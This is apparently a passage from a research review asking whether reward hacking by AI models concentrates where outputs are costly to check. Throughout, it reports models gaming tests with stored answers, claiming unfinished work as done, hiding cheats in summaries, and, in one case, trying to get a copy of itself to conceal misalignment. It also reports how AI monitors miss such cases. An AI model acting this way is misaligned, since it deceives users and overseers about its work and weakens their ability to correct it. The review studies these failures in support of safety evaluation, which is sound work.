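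About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding faults. Only 3.6% required the judge to determine whether the answer was true. Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance may explain the decline, but they did not test this by changing the weights. Someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain but can hardly list all the ways an answer might mislead.

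This fits the multitask model, in which effort moves away from whatever the employer does not measure. It also suggests that the difficulty of checking plays a role, since verifying every claim in a long medical answer takes knowledge and time. But conciseness fell by 2.91 points, far more than factual correctness, even though a reader can easily see that an answer is bloated. The rubrics mostly failed to penalize factual errors or bloat, regardless of how hard each was to check.

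### Does cost predict exploits?

Training depends only on scores, so the effort needed to check an output can predict exploits only if it correlates with how much the evaluator overscores the output or how easily training can reach it.

Optimism and reachability have been the better predictors. Together they identified the first exploit in 21 of 22 runs by Lyu and colleagues, and reachability determined whether Egashira's models learned to exploit the word "python". Every exploit in both studies was easy to recognize. These results show that an exploit does not have to be hard to check, but they cannot show how common easily checked exploits are in practice. The researchers mostly studied errors that were easy to check because they needed ones that a computer could identify with certainty.

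Cost can still be one cause of optimism. Mahmoud and colleagues note that developers keep using weak judges partly because strong ones are more expensive to run. Subtle errors are another cause. Gupta and Joshi report that the miss rate of one AI judge without an answer key rose from 32% to 83% as the models it was judging became stronger. But accuracy does not simply rise with expense. GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller version of the strong judge, wrongly credited 5.0% of medical criteria, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge and 10.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Many of the worst flaws were also unrelated to expense, such as a formula without a term for precision or a program that accepted the first number it found.

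How readily a policy produces an error also matters, and this partly supports Bowkis and colleagues. The lone curly bracket is trivial to reject, but a normal policy almost never writes one. Half-met criteria take more care to detect, and the medical models were already producing many of them at the first measurement. If the errors that take more effort to check are usually ordinary mistakes, training may reinforce them before it finds a strange trick that the evaluator would always accept.

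Longer training may also change the balance, because it tends to favour whatever the evaluator misses most often. That could be errors that take a lot of effort to check, as in the exploitation claim, or an open loophole like the single colon.

None of these studies separated the work of checking from the other two factors. That would require pairs of exploits that start out equally common and fool the evaluator equally often, but differ greatly in how much work a proper check takes. If only those two factors matter, neither exploit in a pair should have an advantage. Until someone runs that test, the best-supported view is that training exploits errors that the evaluator rewards and the policy can reach, and that the work of checking is one of several reasons why an evaluator rewards them. Before training, a developer can estimate how much the evaluator rewards an error and how easily the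 policy can reach it, whereas knowing that a task takes a lot of work to check does not reveal which exploit a model will find.

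## Audits of the test suites that grade code

Code is the standard example of work that is easy to verify, because a computer can run a program's tests automatically. Models still exploit these tests. This is compatible with the claim that optimization exploits evaluators where checking takes a lot of work, because fully checking a program can take far more work than running its tests. But the exploits support the claim only if they occur mainly where a full check takes a lot of work.

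Complete tests are hard to write. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two common weaknesses, code that the tests never run and behaviour that they run but don't check properly. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how often a set of tests reproduces a reported bug, rejects every wrong fix in a sample and accepts every correct one. The best AI-written tests reproduced the bug on 59% of tasks but met all three conditions on only 9%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of research on automatic bug fixing.

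### Patches that pass but behave differently

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for weaknesses in the tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from two of its twelve software projects. Each task includes a description of a bug or missing feature (the *issue*), a set of tests, and the code change (the *patch*) that the project's developers accepted as the fix. Rajan gave an AI model the issue, the tests that a fix has to pass, and the first 30 lines of the accepted patch, and asked it for patches that passed the tests without solving the issue.

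A patch that passes could be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the accepted fix. If the changed lines were the same apart from details such as spacing and comments, the patch did not count as an exploit. For the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script on both versions and counted the patch as an exploit if any result differed.

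Claude Sonnet 4 produced patches that passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks. On three of these, its only passing patches were copies of the accepted fix, which left 11 exploitable tasks, or 22.4%. The table compares this rate with a stronger attacker's.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted an exploit | Tasks where an exploit failed to match the fix on a case in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
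| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. When it could see part of the fix, it found 28, 29 and 28 exploitable tasks in those runs, 35 different tasks in total. The tests did not change, so the share of tasks found exploitable depends on the attacker as well as on the tests. The last row is closest to ordinary training, where the policy does not see the accepted fix, although this attacker still saw the tests. In that condition, 28 of the 91 passing patches matched the accepted fix. The correct fix may have been the shortest way to pass, or the model may have remembered it from its training data.

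A patch can behave differently from the accepted fix and still be correct, because an issue usually leaves some choices open. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an earlier audit, PatchDiff, in which 260 of 877 patches behaved differently from the accepted fix. In a sample of 77 differences, reviewers judged 22 patches incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. The last column of the table is therefore the safer guide to how often the tests accept wrong work. When Rajan counted only the Sonnet 4 patches that a human reader considered real hacks, the rate was 16.3%.

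Many of the exploits were crude. Some worked only for the exact values in the tests, and others checked whether a test was running and behaved correctly only then. They passed because the tests covered no other values or conditions. A programmer who read the patch would often see the trick immediately, and a better check would have taken little extra effort.

### Wrong fixes in released training data

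Attacks show what a set of tests would accept, which can be very different from what a model normally submits. Rajan therefore also looked at data already used for training. The SWE-smith developers released 5,016 records of an AI agent solving programming tasks, which they had used to train a coding model. They had included only records whose final patch passed the tests.

Rajan ran 873 of these patches, leaving out any whose text matched the accepted fix. On some input, 530 (61%) behaved differently from the fix, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed the 169 and labeled 60 as wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. It labeled 91 as harmless, often because they differed only in the order or format of the results, and left 18 undecided. A second model agreed on 56 of the 60 and added 32 more. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must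 label a patch wrong and 10.5% if one is enough, though no person checked the labels.

The same kind of audit found wrong fixes in 5.4% of 485 patches from R2E-Gym, another training set, and in 2.3% of 384 patches from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. Both rates are far below the attack rates. The tasks were different, but reachability would also predict this gap, since an agent trying to solve a problem seldom writes the sort of patch an attacker looks for.

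Most of the wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete or broke something else. In SWE-smith's data, at least one patch checked for the random numbers the tests used and returned stored answers. The audits do not show whether training on such patches makes a model produce more of them. Rajan cites one experiment, on tests that already had leaks, in which the leaks made a difference of only 0.20 points on new problems.

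### Why models do better on exploitable tasks

If models exploit weak tests, they should pass exploitable tasks more often than others. Rajan checked this with the published results of 134 AI systems on the same 49 tasks. On average, the systems passed 63.5% of the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in its first run, and 25.7% of the other 21. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the gap was still 28.6 percentage points.

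Most of this gap arises because the label "exploitable" mainly identifies tasks that a model can pass at all. An exploit has to pass the tests, and on some tasks that is hard to do, honestly or not. Sonnet 5.5 got a patch of some kind through the tests on only 32 tasks, including all 28 exploitable ones. When Rajan compared those 32 with the remaining tasks, the gap was almost the same, at 27.1 points.

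To separate the two explanations, Rajan drew random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty and the same number of tasks that the attacker could pass. About 9% of these sets had a gap at least as large as that of the exploitable tasks, so a single run was not good evidence that weak tests raised the scores. Rajan then pooled the three runs and counted tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had exploited in at least two of them. Only 1.4% of random sets matched the gap for those tasks. Weak tests therefore probably raise pass rates somewhat, but by much less than 28.6 points.

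### How much wrong work passes

Other audits report rates from under 1% to more than 50%, partly because they use different definitions of what counts as wrong. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 runs in which leading models passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each run, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description and wrote new tests for any that the program seemed to break. It kept a test only if the accepted solution passed, and a second agent removed tests of anything the description did not require. By this standard, 34.4% of the passing programs broke a requirement.

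The rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark designed to avoid weak tests, was 43.5%. Rajan studied 1,344 passing patches from a later version and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits covered different models and runs, but their first steps gave similar results, since 542 of Rajan's patches (40%) also differed from the accepted solution on a stated requirement. Two AI reviewers both called 47 of these wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12. The audits therefore probably disagree mostly about which differences matter. To decide that, someone has to work out what the task required, which takes a lot of effort even when running the code takes almost none.

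Other audits attacked the tests directly. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that AI agents could pass 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks (16%) without solving them. The attackers found the most intricate exploits only when they could read the grading code. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) lists 34 tasks whose tests accepted something that was not a solution, 20 of which could be exploited only by an attacker with full knowledge of the grading. One test looked for the right number anywhere in an answer file, so it accepted a file that listed millions of numbers, though anyone who opened the file would have seen that it wasn't an answer.

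Expert reviewers seem to find fewer weak tests than attackers do, perhaps because reviewers have to imagine what a test might let through instead of trying it. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on a benchmark of 731 tasks, and the project repaired or removed 480 of them. The main fault was tests that checked too little in only 34 cases. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and found exploits on 23. When OpenAI audited the original benchmark, human reviewers named lenient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and AI agents supervised by a researcher found them in 4.1%.

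Some benchmarks err mainly by rejecting correct work. Dan and colleagues found 141 tasks whose tests required something the instructions never mentioned, and 247 with faults in the grading software or its setup. OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified showed a similar pattern. In 35.5% of the problems it examined, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. But OpenAI had chosen problems that one of its models often failed, so its sample would contain few lenient tests, which models usually pass.

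Some exploits don't depend on weak tests. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked the source website, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The copied programs were correct, so even perfect tests would have accepted them, but simply comparing them with the published solutions exposes the copying.

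### Whether larger programs are easier to exploit

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on size. It gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as sorting or combining tables in a database. Hidden tests used several features together, as a real user would. The paper measured the gap between the share of visible tests and the share of hidden tests that a program passed.

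The gap grew with program size. Its 90th percentile across runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Larger programs also had fewer tests for their size.

| Size of the reference program | Average lines of code | Average number of visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
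| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

This fits the error claim fairly well. A larger program takes more work to check fully, the evaluator's budget stayed about the same, and more faults got through. But the remedy this explanation suggests did not work reliably. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on another task and barely changed on several others.

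The study is weaker evidence for the exploitation claim. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but a program would also have a gap if its author could not finish it. Weaker models had larger gaps, and deliberate exploits were rare. Most failures came from features that worked alone but not together.

In one run, the search procedure did select an exploit. An agent had written a genuine compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected a later version that only stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, and so passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. The task was one of the largest of its kind, but a programmer could recognize the exploit on sight because it was a long table of stored answers.

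The rates in *TestJack* also tend to rise with the size of the task. They were 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks are repairs to existing code; 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger changes; and 43.5% on DeepSWE. The highest rate, 53.6%, was on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long tasks, but that figure comes from only 28 runs on two tasks. The benchmarks also differ in their programming languages, the models that attempted them and how their tests were written.

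The same trend could arise simply because longer programs have more requirements that the tests do not cover. Suppose a program has a 2% chance of breaking each of these requirements. With 10 of them, 18% of programs would break at least one, and with 50, 64% would. A user would be right to trust the longer program less, even though the tests were no worse at catching any particular fault.

By contrast, in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), only 4 of 216 programs for small contest problems (1.85%) failed the contest site's full set of tests after passing the benchmark's own. This low rate may be due as much to good tests as to short programs, because contest organizers design their tests to catch wrong solutions.

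Two further results suggest that size is only part of the explanation. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports that agents tried to exploit the grading on 15 of its 20 tasks, but none of the exploits earned a reward because the authors had hardened the grading. Yet Yao and colleagues found that 15 of the 28 passing programs they examined from this benchmark broke a requirement. The hardening apparently stopped deliberate exploits but did not catch ordinary omissions.

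*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested the effect of task difficulty separately. It placed the same loopholes in easy and hard versions of three puzzle games. The hard version of a word game, for example, allowed fewer guesses. Most models used the loopholes more often as the games got harder. The loopholes were no harder to detect in the hard versions, so the models were responding to the difficulty of winning honestly. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in training, where exploits took hold only on problems the policy could rarely solve.

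Scientific tasks do not fit a simple rule about cost either. Rajan gave an AI agent up to an hour to attack each of 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check results such as fitted measurements and reconstructed maps. The agent exploited none of them. But when Rajan corrupted correct results in known ways, such as by adding noise or scaling them, 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong values. The attacks had found none of these errors, so a grader that an attacker fails to exploit can still accept wrong work.

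None of these audits compared how long a careful reviewer would need for each task with how often models exploited it. Program size is only a rough substitute for review time, since a long program can have a simple structure and a short one can contain a bug like Bloch's that goes unnoticed for years.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification removes the most obvious weakness of tests, which is that they check only some inputs. A developer writes a *specification*, an exact statement of what a program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it on every possible input. The check is exact if it runs, but in one task Rajan's attacker got a proof accepted by switching off part of the proof checker. Apart from such faults in the surrounding software, someone must still judge whether the specification matches what its author meant.

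In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A program earned 1 if the verifier proved it correct and 0.1 if it compiled but was not proved correct. Programs that changed the specification or turned off verification earned nothing. On problems outside the training set, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

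Tan then read the model's answers to five of these problems and found that part of the gain came from poor specifications. One problem called for a calculation, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model wrote a program that always returned zero. Another specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met the specifications.

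Tan then had another AI model rate a wider pool of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, revealed little of the answer and were not trivial. In a new training run on these tasks, the reward on unseen problems peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The difference from the first run's 0.581 does not measure how much of that result was exploitation, because the new tasks were also harder and Tan had changed the answer format.

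These failures only partly fit the idea that exploits occur where checking takes a lot of work. Anyone who read the first specification would see that zero should not be a correct answer. Checking one such statement takes a minute, but checking thousands takes weeks. In more ambitious work, even one statement can take a long time. Tan mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to verify an advanced mathematical result by computer, in which a team of experts needed a month to translate the statement of one key theorem before proving it.

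Developers can automate some of this work. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications and tests each specification on input-output pairs that the program could never produce. A good specification rejects these pairs, while one that requires only a non-negative number accepts many of them. However, the method treats the existing program as correct, so a specification that exactly describes a mistake in the program will score well. Only someone who knows what the program was meant to do can tell that the specification is wrong.

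## What users and developers report about AI agents at work

A developer who gives an AI agent a large job often lacks a complete set of tests for the result and relies partly on the agent's own account of what it did. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes at length how such accounts mislead. It draws mainly on his work with Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

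### Greenblatt's account

The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt saw this mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard for a program to check. The parts the models skipped were usually the harder ones, where nobody would see at once whether the work was done.

In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between jobs while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

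He saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, perhaps because he had started giving the models harder tasks. In one case, several agents were separately trying to raise the same score, and one cheated. Another agent was assigned to merge their methods and describe the differences, but it did not clearly mention the cheating, so he wasted time improving a combined method that included the cheat. In work on software attacks, models sometimes simulated part of an attack, which is a legitimate intermediate step, but then presented mostly simulated results as full successes.

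On some kinds of task, the models cheated well over half the time. They cheated most often when the task was very hard, no program could grade it cleanly, and the cheat was close to something they should have been doing anyway. These conditions resemble the factors that mattered in the training experiments: few correct answers competing with the exploit, a high miss rate, and an exploit that was easy to find.

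A second AI acting as a reviewer usually gave an accurate picture if Greenblatt told it what kind of cheating to look for, but a confident write-up sometimes convinced it that nothing was wrong. His targeted remedies fixed about 80% of one problem and about 50% of another. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately when its agents had already used AI reviews to decide what to do next. Greenblatt did not measure this effect, but if his impression is right, optimizing against one reviewer partly fools others too, even without any training.

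He thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader notices a broken section but overlooks a missing one, the model scores better by leaving out the hard part and not mentioning it. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it more to habits and motivated reasoning than to a plan to deceive. One reader of the post added that appearing to succeed also takes less work than succeeding.

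Some of this behaviour may have a cause other than costly checking. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), while Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, stopped later. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalized long attempts or cut them off at the limit. That would explain why a model stops early even when its work is easy to check, but not why it then claims to have finished.

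Many of these failures were also easy to uncover with a direct question. They fit his explanation only if the graders in training didn't ask such questions or look for what was missing.

He warns that his usage is unusual. He often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects the problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with a model on ordinary software. He had also heard that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversold its work less but was less competent at loosely specified tasks.

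### Replies from laboratory staff and users

An employee of an AI laboratory, who sometimes describes current models as fairly well aligned, praised the post but thought it left out good news. The commenter argued that current models do not scheme or pursue harmful goals across many situations, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Some careful researchers had expected worse from models this capable. Still, the commenter did not consider current models aligned enough to automate alignment research.

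Greenblatt agreed with much of this, though he was less sure that no models reason about how to satisfy their graders. He also acknowledged that he had been wrong to expect companies not to release models that cheated so visibly. He had thought the problem would be easy to train away.

Other commenters described similar experiences. One wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a program, then dismissed the failing test as a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking whether it had failed before. A user can check this by running the test on the old version. Another commenter quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper in theoretical physics. Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match, left out a source of uncertainty as too large, and changed a curve to make it look smoother. When Schwartz asked it to look for further mistakes, it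 reported none, and he decided that he would have to check every step himself, which few people could have done.

One reply distinguished work that stays hard to check from work that is hard to check only at first. A strategic plan may be almost impossible to judge today but fairly easy in six months, so developers could collect ratings later, much as Liang and colleagues did with their simulated shoppers.

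Several people questioned whether "misalignment" was the right word for failures that might come from a lack of ability. Greenblatt concedes in his post that many of the examples are ambiguous. The tasks in his worst examples were hard to do as well as hard to check, so a lack of ability, rather than exploitation of weak checking, could explain those failures.

### Hard to do or hard to check?

Difficulty in doing a task and difficulty in checking it could both encourage cheating. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct work and rejects all honest failures. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, it earns a reward with probability 0.9s. A cheat does better if the evaluator accepts it with a probability above 0.9s. That threshold is 81% when honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, and 9% when they succeed 10% of the time. On an impossible task, any cheat with a chance of passing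 does better than an honest attempt. Harder tasks therefore lower the threshold, while difficult checking may make the evaluator more likely to accept a cheat.

Researchers can separate the two by giving a model coding tasks whose tests no honest program can pass. These tasks are as hard as possible, but cheating is easy to detect because any program that passes must have cheated. Anthropic reports such results in its *system cards*, the documents that developers publish about their tests of new models. The figures below come from the Claude Opus 4.7 card, as reproduced in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Mythos Preview is a more capable model that Anthropic did not release for general use.

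| Model | Attempts to cheat by default | Attempts to cheat when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, so Anthropic may have made only 40 attempts per condition. If so, the default rates of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview differ by three attempts.

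Models also cheated on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. According to *Reward Hacking*, which summarizes Anthropic's findings, Mythos Preview cheated 13.3% of the time by default and 3.8% when told not to. The instruction did not help with Opus 4.6, which cheated 24.0% of the time by default and 31.6% when told not to.

OpenAI's best-known figure measures how often a model falsely claims to have finished a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the test, which was run by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, against 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour.

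Such rates depend heavily on what researchers count as deception. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the rate on the impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% under a stricter definition. The 45% and 29% figures therefore don't show that Claude cheats more than GPT.

The results show that models can cheat often even when the cheating is easy to detect. This makes task difficulty a serious alternative to how hard the work is to check as a predictor of where models cheat. It also agrees with the experiments in which exploits took hold only on problems that a model could rarely solve. But the published rates cover only impossible tasks. Without rates for similar tasks that a model could solve honestly, it is unclear how much of the cheating is due to difficulty.

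The cheating is also easy to detect mainly for the researchers, who know that the task is impossible. A user who doesn't know this may take a passing test as a sign of success. The model's habits also come from training, where graders may have missed the same tricks. Instructions matter too. A sentence telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat cut its cheating rate from 45% to 12.5%, although the tasks became no easier to do and no harder to check.

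One of Anthropic's tests comes close to the opposite combination, a task that is easy to do but laborious to check. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test in which Anthropic gave models the record of a coding session where something had gone wrong, such as a missing feature or a design decision that nobody had approved. Anthropic then asked for a summary, sometimes adding "Looks like you did a great job!" The model only had to mention the problem, but a user would probably not have noticed it. Mythos Preview left out important problems in 27.6% of its summaries.

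Models can therefore often omit problems even when being honest takes little skill. A model might still have overlooked the problem, although Greenblatt found that models usually named a flaw as soon as he asked whether there was one. Some of the problems were also easy to check, since anyone can rerun a failing test. A proper experiment would test the same model on both easy and hard tasks, with both easy and difficult checks for each, but none of these cards reports one.

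### What happened in newer models

Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on the tasks hardest to check, where experts disagree, programs can't help, and checking the work may be almost as hard as doing it. He also expected the versions easiest to notice and measure to improve first.

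Anthropic's short tests fit this prediction well. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, left problems out of only 3.7% of its summaries. It was also the first Claude model with a perfect score on two related tests. One checked whether a model would report numbers it could see were flawed, and the other checked whether it would trace misleading code through several files instead of guessing. Opus 4.7 had answered wrongly 25% of the time on the second test.

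The improvement carried over to the next model. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had the best results yet on its automated alignment audit. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to bypass restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of responses.

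Some easily measured behaviors did not improve, however. By default, Opus 4.7 cheated on impossible coding tasks as often as Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's models became worse on some measures. GPT-5.5 made false claims of completion about four times as often as GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks.

The news site Transformer reported in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that serious misbehaviour occurred in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from the work of OpenAI's employees. Examples included making up research results and sending sensitive data to unapproved services.

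Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* gives two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours and 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating. Estimates of 16 hours or more are unstable even without cheating, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take that long. Opus 4.8 wrote honest summaries, but Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out.

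The problem shrank quickly on several of Anthropic's short tests, as Greenblatt predicted, but not on every measure or at every company. Nobody has published a comparable series of measurements for long tasks that are hard to check, so it is harder to tell whether the problem shrank on short tests first. Anthropic calls its tests relatively simple "toy" evaluations and thinks they predict less about long sessions, where such failures are most likely. Its card also gives five examples of Opus 4.8 falling short of human researchers. Anthropic labels two of them "fabrication" and two others "cheap verification skipped", so the model could have caught some of its remaining research errors with little effort.

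The same card contains some support for Greenblatt's explanation. Early in training, Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about a grader during tasks that did not mention one. In one task, a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed according to the computer's clock. The model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask the user about the discrepancy. Anthropic took such cases to imply that the model was prioritizing appearing to succeed over succeeding. It saw no clear instances of such explicit reasoning about a grader in the finished model.

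Greenblatt's one-year forecast runs until April 2027. A fair test of it would give newer models tasks that are as hard for them as his were for Opus 4.6. A fixed set of tests becomes easier as models improve, so a falling rate on it may partly reflect greater ability.

### Errors that nobody reports

User reports about AI agents leave out every error that the user mistook for good work. Crude cheating will therefore be overrepresented in them, because it is easier to notice. Without an independent check of the agents' work, the reports also can't be used to calculate what share of errors users miss. Nor are the people who report typical users, since those who have had trouble have more reason to comment, and those who attempt unusually difficult projects are more likely to have trouble.

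Developers can search for misbehaviour more systematically than users can, but they also find some kinds more easily than others. OpenAI tested the AI monitor it uses to look for misbehaviour by coding agents inside the company. The monitor rates the severity of cases from 0 to 4. It recognized serious cases 97.6% of the time in 21 real transcripts that OpenAI labelled level 3, but only 69% of the time in 63 borderline ones.

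OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to simulate misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. The monitor still put 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Human reviewers mainly looked at levels 3 and 4, so they would probably have missed most of these cases. OpenAI was developing further checks to pass unusual cases from the lower levels to reviewers.

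A fall in reported misbehaviour could therefore mean that models behave better or that they avoid detection better. METR (2026) raised this concern about successors to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR had seen the model reason about how it was being tested. If later models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot settle the matter, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

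## Evidence from taxes and public works

User reports leave out the errors that nobody noticed. Tax authorities also miss errors, but they can thoroughly audit people chosen at random, and researchers have varied the chance of an audit in experiments. A tax return works much like a proxy, because the authority wants to tax people's true income but sees only what they report. It can also check some lines of the return far more cheaply than others.

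Studies of taxes and public works can find that people cheat more where checking is costly, or that cheating moves elsewhere when a check improves, but neither finding implies the other.

### Income that somebody else reports

Employers and banks often tell the tax authority how much they have paid someone, so a computer can compare their figure with the taxpayer's. To check income that only the taxpayer reports, such as a shopkeeper's cash sales, an auditor has to go through the records.

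Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties reported and substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The earlier audits and the letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but neither changed how much third-party-reported income they declared.

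The experiment randomized audits and letters, not third-party reporting. People who want to evade tax may choose work that pays in cash, so some of the difference may come from who earns each kind of income. But auditors probably find a smaller share of hidden income where there are few records, which would make the true difference larger than the measured one.

The pattern is similar in the United States. The IRS, the federal tax authority, estimates that people misreport 1% of income when a third party reports it and withholds tax, as employers do with wages. The rate is 6% when a third party reports the income but withholds nothing, and 55% when there is little or no third-party reporting, as with the earnings of many small businesses.

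A computer can compare the figures with or without withholding, so the cost of checking does not explain the difference between 1% and 6%. The cost of checking better explains the much larger difference between 6% and 55%, although honest mistakes probably contribute too, because a third party's report reminds taxpayers of the right figure as well as informing the authority.

These rates also come from older data than their date suggests. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* uses the 1% and 55% rates to explain the agency's projections for 2022, which were still its latest in November 2026. But according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), those projections assume that people comply at the rates found in audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Even these audits, which serve as the reference standard, missed some income, so the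 agency adds a statistical estimate of it. Part of the measured misreporting is therefore inferred.

### Ecuadorian firms and their costs

In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to check one line of the corporate tax return. The authority could estimate a firm's revenue from its customers' purchase records, credit card sales, and customs and bank data. It had collected digital purchase records since 2007 but at first used them only in special cases. In 24% of returns for 2009 and 2010, firms reported less revenue than these sources showed. Firms misreported revenue while the authority was not checking it, even though checking would already have taken little effort.

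In 2011 and 2012, the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms whose reported revenue was too low, asking them to correct their returns. The business year those returns covered was over, so firms could change only what they reported. At most 19% of firms in any round filed a new return. The authority could not prosecute a firm for ignoring the request unless it had delivered the notice by hand, which was expensive.

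The first round of notices did not mention the authority's revenue figure. Firms that raised their reported revenue did so by an average of 36 cents per dollar of the discrepancy. Later notices gave the figure, and the average increase rose to 93 cents per dollar. More than a third of the firms that filed a new return after these notices matched the authority's figure exactly, even though it left out most cash sales and was therefore usually too low. The authority did not assign firms to the rounds at random, but the exact matches make it fairly clear that firms were responding to the figure.

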